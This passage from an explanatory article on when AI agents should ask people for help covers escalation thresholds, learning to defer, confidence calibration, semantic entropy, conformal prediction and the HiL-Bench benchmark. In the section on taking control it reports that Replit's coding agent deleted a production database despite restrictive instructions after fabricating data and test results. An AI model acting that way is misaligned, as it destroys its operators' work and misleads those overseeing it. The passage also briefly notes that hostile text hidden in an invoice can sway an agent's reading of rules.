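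Someone still has to estimate c. *Coordinates*, a paper about forecasting when people are available, describes a system that let users assign a dollar cost to interruptions based on the type of meeting and the time of day. The system then averaged these costs, weighting each by how likely the user was to be in that situation. If there is a 60% chance that a manager is in a meeting where an interruption costs $20, and an interruption otherwise costs $5, the expected cost is $14. For a $500 decision, that would raise the threshold from 3% to 4.8%.

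### Learning to defer

The simplest form of the reject option assigns the same penalty to every case it passes on, even though people are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", which replaces the fixed penalty with the expected loss from the person's decision in each case. They prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same in every case. With learning to defer, the system has to estimate the h in the threshold separately for each case.

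Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a rare type without pigment. Under the reject option, it would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should decide, even when its confidence is low. It should also hand over cases more readily where the doctor is especially good, even when its confidence is fairly high.

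Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a single network to do this. They add a "defer" output to the ordinary categories and train the network on examples that include both the right answer and the person's answer. If asking carries no penalty, the ideal network defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as its own best guess. In their formulation, the penalty can also vary from case to case.

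One experiment used small photographs, each labeled by about fifty people, and simulated an average person by drawing from those labels. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The system handled 52% of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and passed the rest to the simulated person. A simpler method that trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the person's reached 95.1%, slightly below the person alone.

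The results also imply that the simulated person erred on about 6.8% of the photographs the network deferred, compared with 4.8% overall. The network was deferring hard cases, which tend to be harder for people too. A company that uses its staff's error rate on ordinary work as h will therefore set the threshold too low.

Training a system to work with a person can change what it learns, as well as when it asks. A simple model that can't learn everything may do best by concentrating on the cases where people are weak. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with artificial data in which the person was reliable on one of two groups, and their method beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. The method needs records of the person's decisions, which are expensive to collect. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022)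 presents ways to choose which human answers to collect so that fewer are needed.

Combining a classifier with a person can look sensible on average and still treat people unfairly. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated person with equal accuracy on both groups, and 0.449, worse than either, when the system deferred by comparing confidence. A single dollar value for L hides this sort of harm because it adds up losses without regard to who suffers them.

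### A fixed budget of questions

A company may limit the number of questions instead of pricing each one, for instance because its only available clerk can answer 20 a day. The agent should then rank its decisions by how much a question is expected to save, which is (p − h)L − c, and start at the top. The top-ranked decisions may not be the most doubtful ones. With h at 2% and c at $5, a question about a $20,000 payment with a 5% chance of error is expected to save $595, while one about a $500 payment with a 30% chance of error is expected to save $135.

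If the agent in the 1,000-decision example could ask only 20 questions a day, its daily cost would be $5,750. Each additional question would save $135 until it had asked about all 50 doubtful decisions, and a 51st question would add $14 to the cost. The company could therefore pay up to $4,050 a day for the capacity to ask the other 30 questions without losing money, on top of the $5 it already counts for each answer.

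The benefit of asking usually shrinks as the system asks more questions, because real decisions don't fall into two neat groups. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's finding that the threshold gives the rate at which additional rejections remove errors. Rejecting another 100 cases removes about 30 errors from the system's own answers when the threshold is near 30%, but only about five when it is near 5%. A company that wants to eliminate the last few errors will therefore need to ask many more questions.

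An agent that receives its cases one at a time can't rank the whole day's work in advance, so it needs a threshold for asking, based on earlier days. If that threshold is too low, the agent may use up the day's questions by noon and have to settle the afternoon's worst cases alone.

### Mistakes and answers that carry over

In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil the work that depends on it. Suppose an agent performs ten steps, each step costs $50 to redo, and a mistake ruins that step and every later one. A mistake in the first step costs $500 and one in the last costs $50, so the chance of error at which the agent should ask rises from 3% to 12%. An agent with a 5% chance of error should ask at the beginning but not at the end, unless the last step is irreversible, such as sending the money.

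Early mistakes may also make later ones more likely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location after an earlier search had found the right one, and later reported that some setup was missing even though it had already inspected the code that contained it. To check whether such errors cluster, the researchers fitted models to sessions from five software projects and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors in total. A model that took earlier errors into account predicted the new ones better than one that didn't. The same was true in a second collection of 9,017 decisions, which included 270 failures.

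These analyses are exploratory, and the error labels in the first collection are provisional. Recent errors improve prediction, but that doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult session could produce both. Either way, a recent error is a reason to raise the estimate of p.

An answer can also settle later decisions. When a person explains which Hansen sent an invoice and somebody corrects the records, nobody has to ask again next month. If one answer applies to n similar decisions, the cost of asking is spread across them and the threshold becomes h + c/(nL). For a $50 mistake that could recur in 12 monthly invoices, the threshold falls from 12% to 2.8%. The h term doesn't shrink, because a wrong answer would also carry over to the later decisions.

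### Learners that may ask for help

Some researchers have asked whether a system can learn from such answers until it rarely needs help, without causing a disaster first. Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works, which works only if they can recover from their mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner for which some mistakes are irreparable. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Its score is the probability of getting through every step without such a mistake.

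The total risk of disaster has to stay small however long the learner runs, so a low average error rate isn't enough. A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

Plaut and colleagues first show that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They then give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It comes ever closer to the mentor's safety while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. They also assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The learner should ask when a situation is unlike any it has asked about.

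*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to learners that must also get useful work done. It gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A learner that can find out which is which only by trying one has to guess. The paper's learner can ask a mentor instead, and under similar assumptions its average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer.

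These proofs concern long-run behavior, which may take a very long time to reach. The guarantee weakens as describing a situation requires more features. With ten features, running the learner for a thousand times as many steps shrinks the formula's worst-case gap per step by only about 27%. Learners may do much better than the worst case in practice. The proofs also compare the learner with its mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor may become careless too. They still support treating unfamiliarity as a reason to ask, separate from the system's confidence in its answer.

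### Taking control and giving it back

If one error makes others more likely, a single answer from a person may not be enough. The person may need to take over for a while, which goes beyond escalation, and then decide when to let the system continue alone. Yan and colleagues modeled this choice mathematically. In their model, either the AI works alone or a person directs the work with the AI's help. The person's mode has a higher cost, and each switch between modes adds to the total.

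In the model, the rate of new errors is a base rate plus an amount for each past error that fades over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base rate is 0.1 errors an hour and each error adds 0.4, which halves every hour. A single error raises the rate to 0.5, and the rate then falls to 0.3 after one hour and 0.2 after two. When the person checks the work, past errors have less effect. A learning algorithm looks for a policy that balances the quality of the work against supervision, switching and unpredictable results.

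They tested the policy in simulations. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Policy | Starting with the AI alone | Starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without a memory of when errors occurred | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Approximate best possible, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching at the right times worked better than staying in either mode. When the person started in control, the policy that had no memory of when errors occurred did worse than never switching. But two other learning algorithms gained nothing from the same memory, so the benefit may depend on the algorithm.

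The best amount of supervision varied widely with the assumptions. When the system started with the AI alone, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if errors had half their normal tendency to trigger others, 46% at the normal level and 74% at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below normal to 25% above it cut the person's share of the time from 76% to 14%. A company that doesn't know these quantities fairly well can't get a reliable staffing plan from the model.

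The simulations assume that checking stops errors from spreading and that the supervisor sees every relevant error as soon as it happens. The second assumption excludes silent errors, which are the most likely to spread unnoticed. Yan and colleagues also note that their gradual switching isn't an emergency stop. Their clearest real example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results. If past errors are taken into account, those fabrications were a good reason to reconsider how much the agent could do alone.

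### Where the rule fails

The threshold is less reliable when its inputs are wrong, and nobody knows p exactly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also describes the rule as inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, which nearly every practical system uses.

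The cost of a bad estimate depends on how far off it is. In the 1,000-decision example, if the true chance of error is 4% and the agent estimates 2%, it fails to ask and loses $5 on average. If the true chance is 30%, the same estimate loses $135. Small inaccuracies near the threshold therefore cost little. The expensive failures happen when the system's estimate of the chance of error is far too low, and moving the threshold a little won't catch them.

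Losses are also hard to estimate in dollars. A wrong payment might be fixed with a phone call, or it might lose the company a supplier. Precision matters a good deal for small and medium losses, but less for very large ones, since the threshold hardly changes between a $5,000 loss and a $50,000 loss. A company can skip the estimate and choose the threshold directly, as LookOut's users could, but Horvitz observes that this implies a dollar figure anyway. If questions cost $5 and people err 2% of the time, a manager who sets the threshold at 12% is treating a mistake as a $50 loss, and might choose differently after seeing that figure.

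The person's error rate, h, isn't stable either. The testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands refused fewer dangerous ones later in a session, so each question an agent asks may slightly raise h for the next. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts whose performance changes over time.

The most serious problem for the rule is that people may make mistakes in the same cases as the machine. Suppose the person in the 1,000-decision example errs on 25% of the 50 doubtful decisions, because the invoices are ambiguous or because the person tends to accept the agent's suggestion. Each question then saves $20 instead of $135, and asking about all 50 reduces the daily cost from $8,450 to only $7,450. At an error rate of 29%, the questions save nothing. The person's average error rate over all 1,000 decisions could still look low, so a company needs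 to measure h on the cases that the agent escalates.

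## Detecting that a decision is unresolved

A system can compare its chance of error with a threshold only if it can estimate that chance before anyone knows the right answer. In practice it looks for signs of trouble, and several kinds of trigger do this with different evidence:

| Trigger | What goes in | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The proposed action and its details | Whether a limit or ban applies |
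| Requirement checks | The instruction and the records | Whether anything is missing or in conflict |
| Confidence | One answer | A probability that it is right |
| Answer disagreement | Several answers to one question | How widely their meanings differ |
| Conformal prediction | A list of options with scores | Which options are still plausible |
| Unfamiliarity tests | The case and a store of earlier cases | How far the case lies from the earlier ones |

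### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the action the agent is about to take with a list or a limit. For example, a company might require a person to review any payment above $10,000, any change to a supplier's bank details, and any action outside the accounts system. The rule gives the same result for the same action every time, and the company can test it before the agent starts work.

Rules are especially useful for irreversible actions, where even a low chance of error may be too high. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person. Two runs with the same risk of failure can therefore differ in how much they need human review.

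A rule misses cases its author didn't foresee. A $10,000 limit on payments made without approval lets through a wrong payment of $9,900, or two wrong payments of $6,000. A ban on the delete command does nothing if the agent runs a script that deletes the same files. Rules also stop correct actions as readily as wrong ones, so a long list of them brings back the approval fatigue that escalation should avoid.

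Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose four layers of rules, all of which an action must satisfy. In an accounts department, a global rule might forbid sending customer data outside the company, and a workflow rule might cap payments. An agent-specific rule might let the agent read bank details but not edit them, and a situational rule might freeze all entries during the year-end audit. Before each consequential action, the agent's own language model reads the rules and decides whether to proceed, change its plan or escalate.

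A language model can apply rules that a simple comparison can't express, such as "hold payments to suppliers we are in dispute with". Bandara and colleagues argue that this makes compliance more robust than a filter outside the agent would. But they acknowledge that the same model can reach different verdicts on the same question, and that hostile text, which could be hidden in an invoice, can change how it interprets the rules. A spending limit in ordinary code has neither problem, so it seems safer to keep the hard limits in code and let the model handle only the rules that need interpretation.

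### Missing and conflicting requirements

In the simplest requirement check, ordinary code confirms that an invoice has a supplier, an amount and a currency before the agent can enter it. Other checks compare values that should agree, such as the total and the sum of the lines. A check also fails if a search that should return one supplier returns two, which is how the system would detect the problem with the Hansen invoice.

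Gaps in everyday language are harder to find. "Pay Hansen what we owe them" could mean the invoices that are due this week or all the open ones. An agent can write out both readings, work out the payment under each, and ask only if the payments differ. If no open invoice is due after this week, both readings lead to the same payment.

Comparing readings of a request can also help separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, which a single uncertainty score can't do. Lin and colleagues describe a method that clarifies the question in several ways and compares the answers. Different answers across the clarified versions point to an ambiguous request, while varying answers to the same version suggest that the model doesn't know. The person who made the request can resolve an ambiguity, but a search may supply a missing fact without interrupting anyone.

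Checks for missing values fail when the agent fills the gap itself. If an invoice gives no currency and the agent enters dollars, the field is no longer blank and the check passes. Lin and colleagues warn that a plausible but wrong value can produce a result that looks valid, which later steps treat as correct. Requiring a source for every value would help, as long as the agent doesn't invent the source too. These checks also can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down.

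### Confidence and calibration

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. A program can also get a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the small pieces of text it produces one at a time. The program can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or it can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

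Multiplying token probabilities to score an answer makes long answers look doubtful. If every token has a probability of 95%, a ten-token answer scores 60% and a twenty-token answer scores 36%. Programs often correct for this by taking an average per token.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers given with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices with these results:

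| Stated confidence | Invoices | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The usual summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the first and last columns, weighting each by its number of invoices. Here it is 4.4 percentage points. Even a gap of a few points can lose money. With the prices from the earlier example, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 3%. It reports a 1% chance of error for the first 800 invoices, so it doesn't ask about them, but the true figure is 4%. Asking would have saved an average of $5 per invoice, or $4,000 in total.

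A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases to escalate. An agent that reported 91.3% for every invoice in the table would be perfectly calibrated, since that is the overall share correct, but its scores couldn't be used to choose which invoices to escalate. Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent in the table gets 0.75, and the one that always reports the same number gets 0.5.

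A company with enough past cases can correct the scores by replacing 99% with 96%, and so on down the table. This fixes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the invoices stay in the same order. The 32 wrong ones in the top group are still mixed in with 768 right ones.

Current models remain overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several "decision models" and two GPT-6 models on judging whether texts contained hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. All the decision models were overconfident on average, and the GPT-6 models were clearly more so. Most of the decision models had at least 90% confidence in 10 to 30% of their errors. Among the decision models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A company therefore can't rely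 on a calibration figure measured on different cases.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that self-reported confidence did not reliably separate right answers from hallucinated ones across model families. Confidence was usually lower for hallucinated answers than for right ones, but in many settings it was still high.

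Post-training, the stage that turns a raw "base" model into an assistant, may be part of the cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models before and after this stage on 22,267 questions. The base models made most of their errors with low confidence, but post-training raised confidence above 95% on thousands of errors. Stated confidence is also just more text from the same model, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that it depends on how the request is worded and can shift towards what the user seems to prefer.

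### Disagreement among repeated answers

A program can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, instead of asking it how sure it is. Models choose each token partly at random, so an answer the model has little basis for tends to change from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call arbitrary wrong answers of this kind confabulations. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

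Their method first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "the Odense firm sent it" and "it came from Hansen in Odense" count as one answer. The program then measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also sets out, pₖ is the number of answers in group k divided by the total number of answers. Suppose the accounts agent gives ten answers about which firm sent an invoice. Six name the Odense firm, three the Aarhus firm and one a firm in Aalborg. The entropy is

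H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers name the same firm, there is one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

Without the grouping step, ten wordings of one answer would also score 2.30. But the grouping can be wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although the model gave the right year every time.

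Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Semantic entropy needs no examples of past mistakes, but generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

More recent results are less encouraging. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, barely better than chance. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question the tuned models had confidently got wrong, the same invented name recurred in 68.4% of cases. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Farquhar and colleagues got their good results with chat and instruction-tuned models too. The questions may also matter, since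 the confident errors in the 2026 work were concentrated on obscure subjects.

Actions are harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues note that two differently worded database queries may return the same result, while two identical requests may return different results if the data changes between them. Invoices are fairly easy to group because a program can compare the supplier, account and amount. For an agent that browses the web or edits code, someone has to decide what counts as the same action.

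### Scores over a whole task

An agent may take dozens of steps, and its confidence can be accurate for each step but wrong for the whole task. Suppose an agent guesses between the two Hansens and then picks the bank account that belongs to the firm it chose. Each step is right half the time and the agent reports 50% for each, so both scores are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both steps are right, but the true chance is 50%, because the second step is right whenever the first is. Lin and colleagues use a similar example with coin flips, and add that the true chance is zero if one step succeeds only when the other fails.

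In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs, when a company may have the most work to lose.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared how well several kinds of score separated successful runs from failed ones. They tested agents that use tools to serve simulated customers and complete other tasks. They scored one run of each task, and ran each task three more times for the scores based on agreement.

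| Score | Extra work | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The agent's assessment of its own run | One more model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the kinds of action taken | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs and a comparison of the messages | 0.603 |
| Agreement between outcomes, as judged by another model | Three more runs and three judgments | 0.686 |

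These averages are optimistic because they use the best version of each score for each model and dataset, chosen after the results were in. A company would have to choose a version beforehand, and the wrong one can perform worse than chance. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging the token-based scores over the steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using the first step alone gave 0.228. The agent's assessment of its own run was the best low-compute option in most settings, but on airline tasks the AUROC of one version ranged from 0.225 to 0.659 depending on the model.

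With an AUROC that low, failed runs usually look more confident than successful ones, so a trigger would mostly interrupt the agent when it was doing well. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found the same pattern for the overall probability of the text, with AUROCs of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail. Stated confidence was close to chance, at 0.485 and 0.523.

Bouchard and Chauhan mostly used small models, and some of their datasets have few tasks, so the exact rankings are uncertain. They warn against using any of these scores as a safety gate without first testing it on the same model and kind of work.

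Repeating a whole run is also impractical when its actions have real effects. An accounts agent that repeated its task three times would pay the invoice four times, unless the company gave it a test copy of the system. Bouchard and Chauhan tried repeating only the next action, using one model on the airline tasks, and this method's AUROC was at most 0.588.

Timing is another difficulty, because these scores came from completed runs and a trigger has to work before the agent does harm. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. The earlier work it reviews also found confidence at the final step more informative than an average over the run. This matters less for invoices, because the irreversible step comes last and the agent can check its confidence just before paying. If an agent deletes files halfway through a task,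 the most informative score may come only after the deletion.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of plausible options, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a question. The paper's system, KnowNo, works with robots that take instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter.

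KnowNo needs a set of example situations to calibrate on, and the researchers used 400. With a target success rate of 85%, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. In each example, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". A person marks the right one.
2. The model chooses among the options by letter, and the program reads the probability of each letter. Since every option is now a single token, long descriptions no longer look less likely than short ones.
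3. For each example, the program records 1 minus the probability of the right option. A high number means that the model gave the right option little support.
4. The program sorts the 400 numbers and picks a cutoff. It multiplies 401 by 0.85, rounds up to 341, and takes the 341st smallest number.
5. In a new situation, the program keeps every option for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cutoff.
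6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 20% to stay. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both stay and the robot asks a person. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that option stays and the robot acts alone.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its number is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option is in the set whenever the number lands in the lowest 341 places, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. If the person always picks the right option when it is there, the robot chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cutoff slightly, so that this guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples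 they drew.

A stricter target requires more examples. Guaranteeing 99% requires at least 99, because with fewer, the required place in the ranking doesn't exist and no option can be ruled out.

KnowNo can work even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards answering D or E, KnowNo still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Inaccurate probabilities therefore lead to more questions, whereas with an ordinary confidence threshold they would lead to more errors.

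Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the baselines. The main baseline was a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a set level. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and the simpler method at 72%, with the same planning success rate. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. It still asked at least once in 92% of the trials, but the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot doing routine work would presumably ask less.

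The guarantee is an average over all cases. An 85% success rate could mean 95% on easy instructions and far less on difficult ones. Some failures are also silent, because the robot acts without asking when only one option remains, even if that option is wrong.

More seriously, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If a company calibrates its agent on Danish invoices and then buys a German subsidiary, the 85% guarantee no longer applies, and nothing in the calculation shows this. The same resemblance is harder to ensure in tasks with several steps, because each action changes the situations that follow. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model assigned to any of its correct steps. Lin and colleagues caution that standard conformal methods don't directly cover agents whose history affects every step.

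KnowNo also assumes that the text accurately describes the objects in the room, that the robot can physically carry out its plan, and that the person answers correctly. A company that knows its staff's error rate on escalated cases would have to account for it separately.

### Unfamiliar cases

An unfamiliarity test is meant to flag cases unlike those a system has handled before. For example, a program can turn each past invoice into a list of numbers that describes its layout, language, currency and wording, then measure the distance from each new invoice to the most similar old one. If a company escalates any invoice whose distance is greater than that of 99% of ordinary invoices, it can expect about ten false alarms per 1,000 invoices while new invoices resemble the old ones, and many more alarms when it starts receiving invoices in German.

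An unfamiliarity test protects the other triggers as well as the decision itself. Calibration, conformal prediction and detectors trained on examples of mistakes all rely on past cases. Farquhar and colleagues trained one such detector on a model's internal states, and it performed worse on questions from a different dataset. An unfamiliarity test can warn people that a guarantee may no longer hold, though it can't restore it.

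Another approach compares several models trained in slightly different ways. If two models each put the odds at 50–50 between the Odense and Aarhus firms, their agreement suggests that the evidence is balanced, so more training probably wouldn't help. If one model gives Odense a 100% chance and the other gives Aarhus a 100% chance, their average is also 50–50, but the disagreement suggests that their training didn't settle the question. Lin and colleagues explain that with only one model, the usual calculation would attribute all the uncertainty to noise, even if the real cause is missing knowledge. Training several large models is expensive, so researchers often train several small add-ons to one model instead.

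Unfamiliarity is worth testing separately because a model's confidence doesn't always fall when it knows little about a case, as the confident errors about obscure subjects in *The Alignment Paradox* suggest. But the test may flag an invoice because of a supplier's harmless new logo and miss a false bank account number on an invoice with a familiar layout. It also can't detect changes in features the program leaves out when it measures a case's distance from earlier ones.

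### Consistent, confident and wrong

All of these triggers can miss a mistake when the agent's evidence is consistent but doesn't match reality. In the earlier example, an Odense invoice arrives when the records list only the Aarhus firm. The agent may fill every field and report 99% confidence. Ten repeated answers would all be Aarhus, for an entropy of 0, and conformal prediction would leave one option. The invoice looks like hundreds of others, and the amount is under the limit.

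This kind of error is common in tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers to each question in every run. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly to moderately (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. Its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time across all the science questions, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by just four percentage points.

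GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and these questions are much harder than most office work. Ding also found that a smaller model did better when it reasoned step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong. Some of the confident errors recurred across runs by different people with different prompts, and an exploratory check suggested that GPT and Claude models share some of them. Repeating or rewording the question may therefore produce the same mistake.

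Agents can also repeat the same wrong course of action. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on the same tasks and found that consistent behavior generally went with correct answers. On the hard tasks, however, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the grading marked 52 of them wrong. That figure needs some caution because "hard" meant that the models usually failed, and the paper counts only about 70% of the 52 as real mistakes. Such errors don't always come from ignorance. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43% of hallucinations came with high certainty on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge.

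Agreement among a model's repeated answers is evidence that they are correct, but not proof, and the strength of that evidence varies a good deal between models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models financial questions and checked whether eight further answers to each question all agreed. Qwen3-8B was unanimous 82% of the time, and 19% of all its answers were both unanimous and wrong. Its unanimous answers were right about 77% of the time, not much better than its overall 70%. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate overall, at 60%, and unanimous only 36% of the time, but about 86% of its unanimous answers were right. A trigger that escalated every split answer would have sent a person nearly two-thirds of Llama's cases and caught most of its errors. With Qwen, it would have sent only 18% of cases and missed most of the errors.

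## How well AI agents recognise when to ask

An agent that estimates its uncertainty well must still stop when it is unsure, ask a person the right question and use the answer. In April 2026 Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, published a benchmark of whether coding agents do this. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading models could already solve, hid some of the necessary information and gave the agents a way to ask for it. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks with complete information, but 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask.

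### Tasks with hidden blockers

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software problems from large, real codebases, and half require the agent to turn a question in everyday language into a database query. Experts planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a gap or conflict that the agent can't resolve from anything it has access to.

About 42% of the blockers in HiL-Bench are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries "in the Middle East", a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. For example, one request is for statistics on schools in northern California, but the schools named are in the south. These categories leave out cases where the agent knows what to do but lacks permission.

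Agents can discover most blockers only after they start work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases, the share of blockers it found fell from about 60% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most blockers.

A second language model plays the person. It has a list of the blockers and their answers, and it gives an answer only if the agent's question targets one of the blockers. It replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including very broad questions. A question that covers two blockers gets at most one answer. These strict rules make the scores repeatable, though a helpful colleague would be more forgiving.

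Elfeki and colleagues kept a task in HiL-Bench only if models almost never solved it without asking questions and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers. This makes guessing nearly useless. But because every task requires questions, the benchmark can't show whether an agent would avoid asking unnecessary questions when its instructions are complete.

### Calculating Ask-F1

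The benchmark scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines their precision (here, the share that target a blocker) with their recall (the share of blockers they resolve):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks five questions. Three are relevant, but two of those concern the same blocker, so the agent resolves only two blockers. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 2/4, or 50%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 55%.

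Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. In an example from the paper, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two would be 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Ask-F1 doesn't account for the cost of mistakes and interruptions. The accounts agent's original trigger, with 67% precision and 80% recall, would score 73%. The more sensitive trigger, with 32% precision and 96% recall, would score 48%. The original trigger therefore scores higher whatever a wrong payment costs, even though the sensitive one was the better choice once a wrong payment cost more than about $590. The score is useful for comparing models, but a company shouldn't use it to decide how often its own agent asks.

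### A low pass rate and its causes

The results below come from the copy of Elfeki and colleagues' paper on Scale's site and match Scale's leaderboard. Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
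| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
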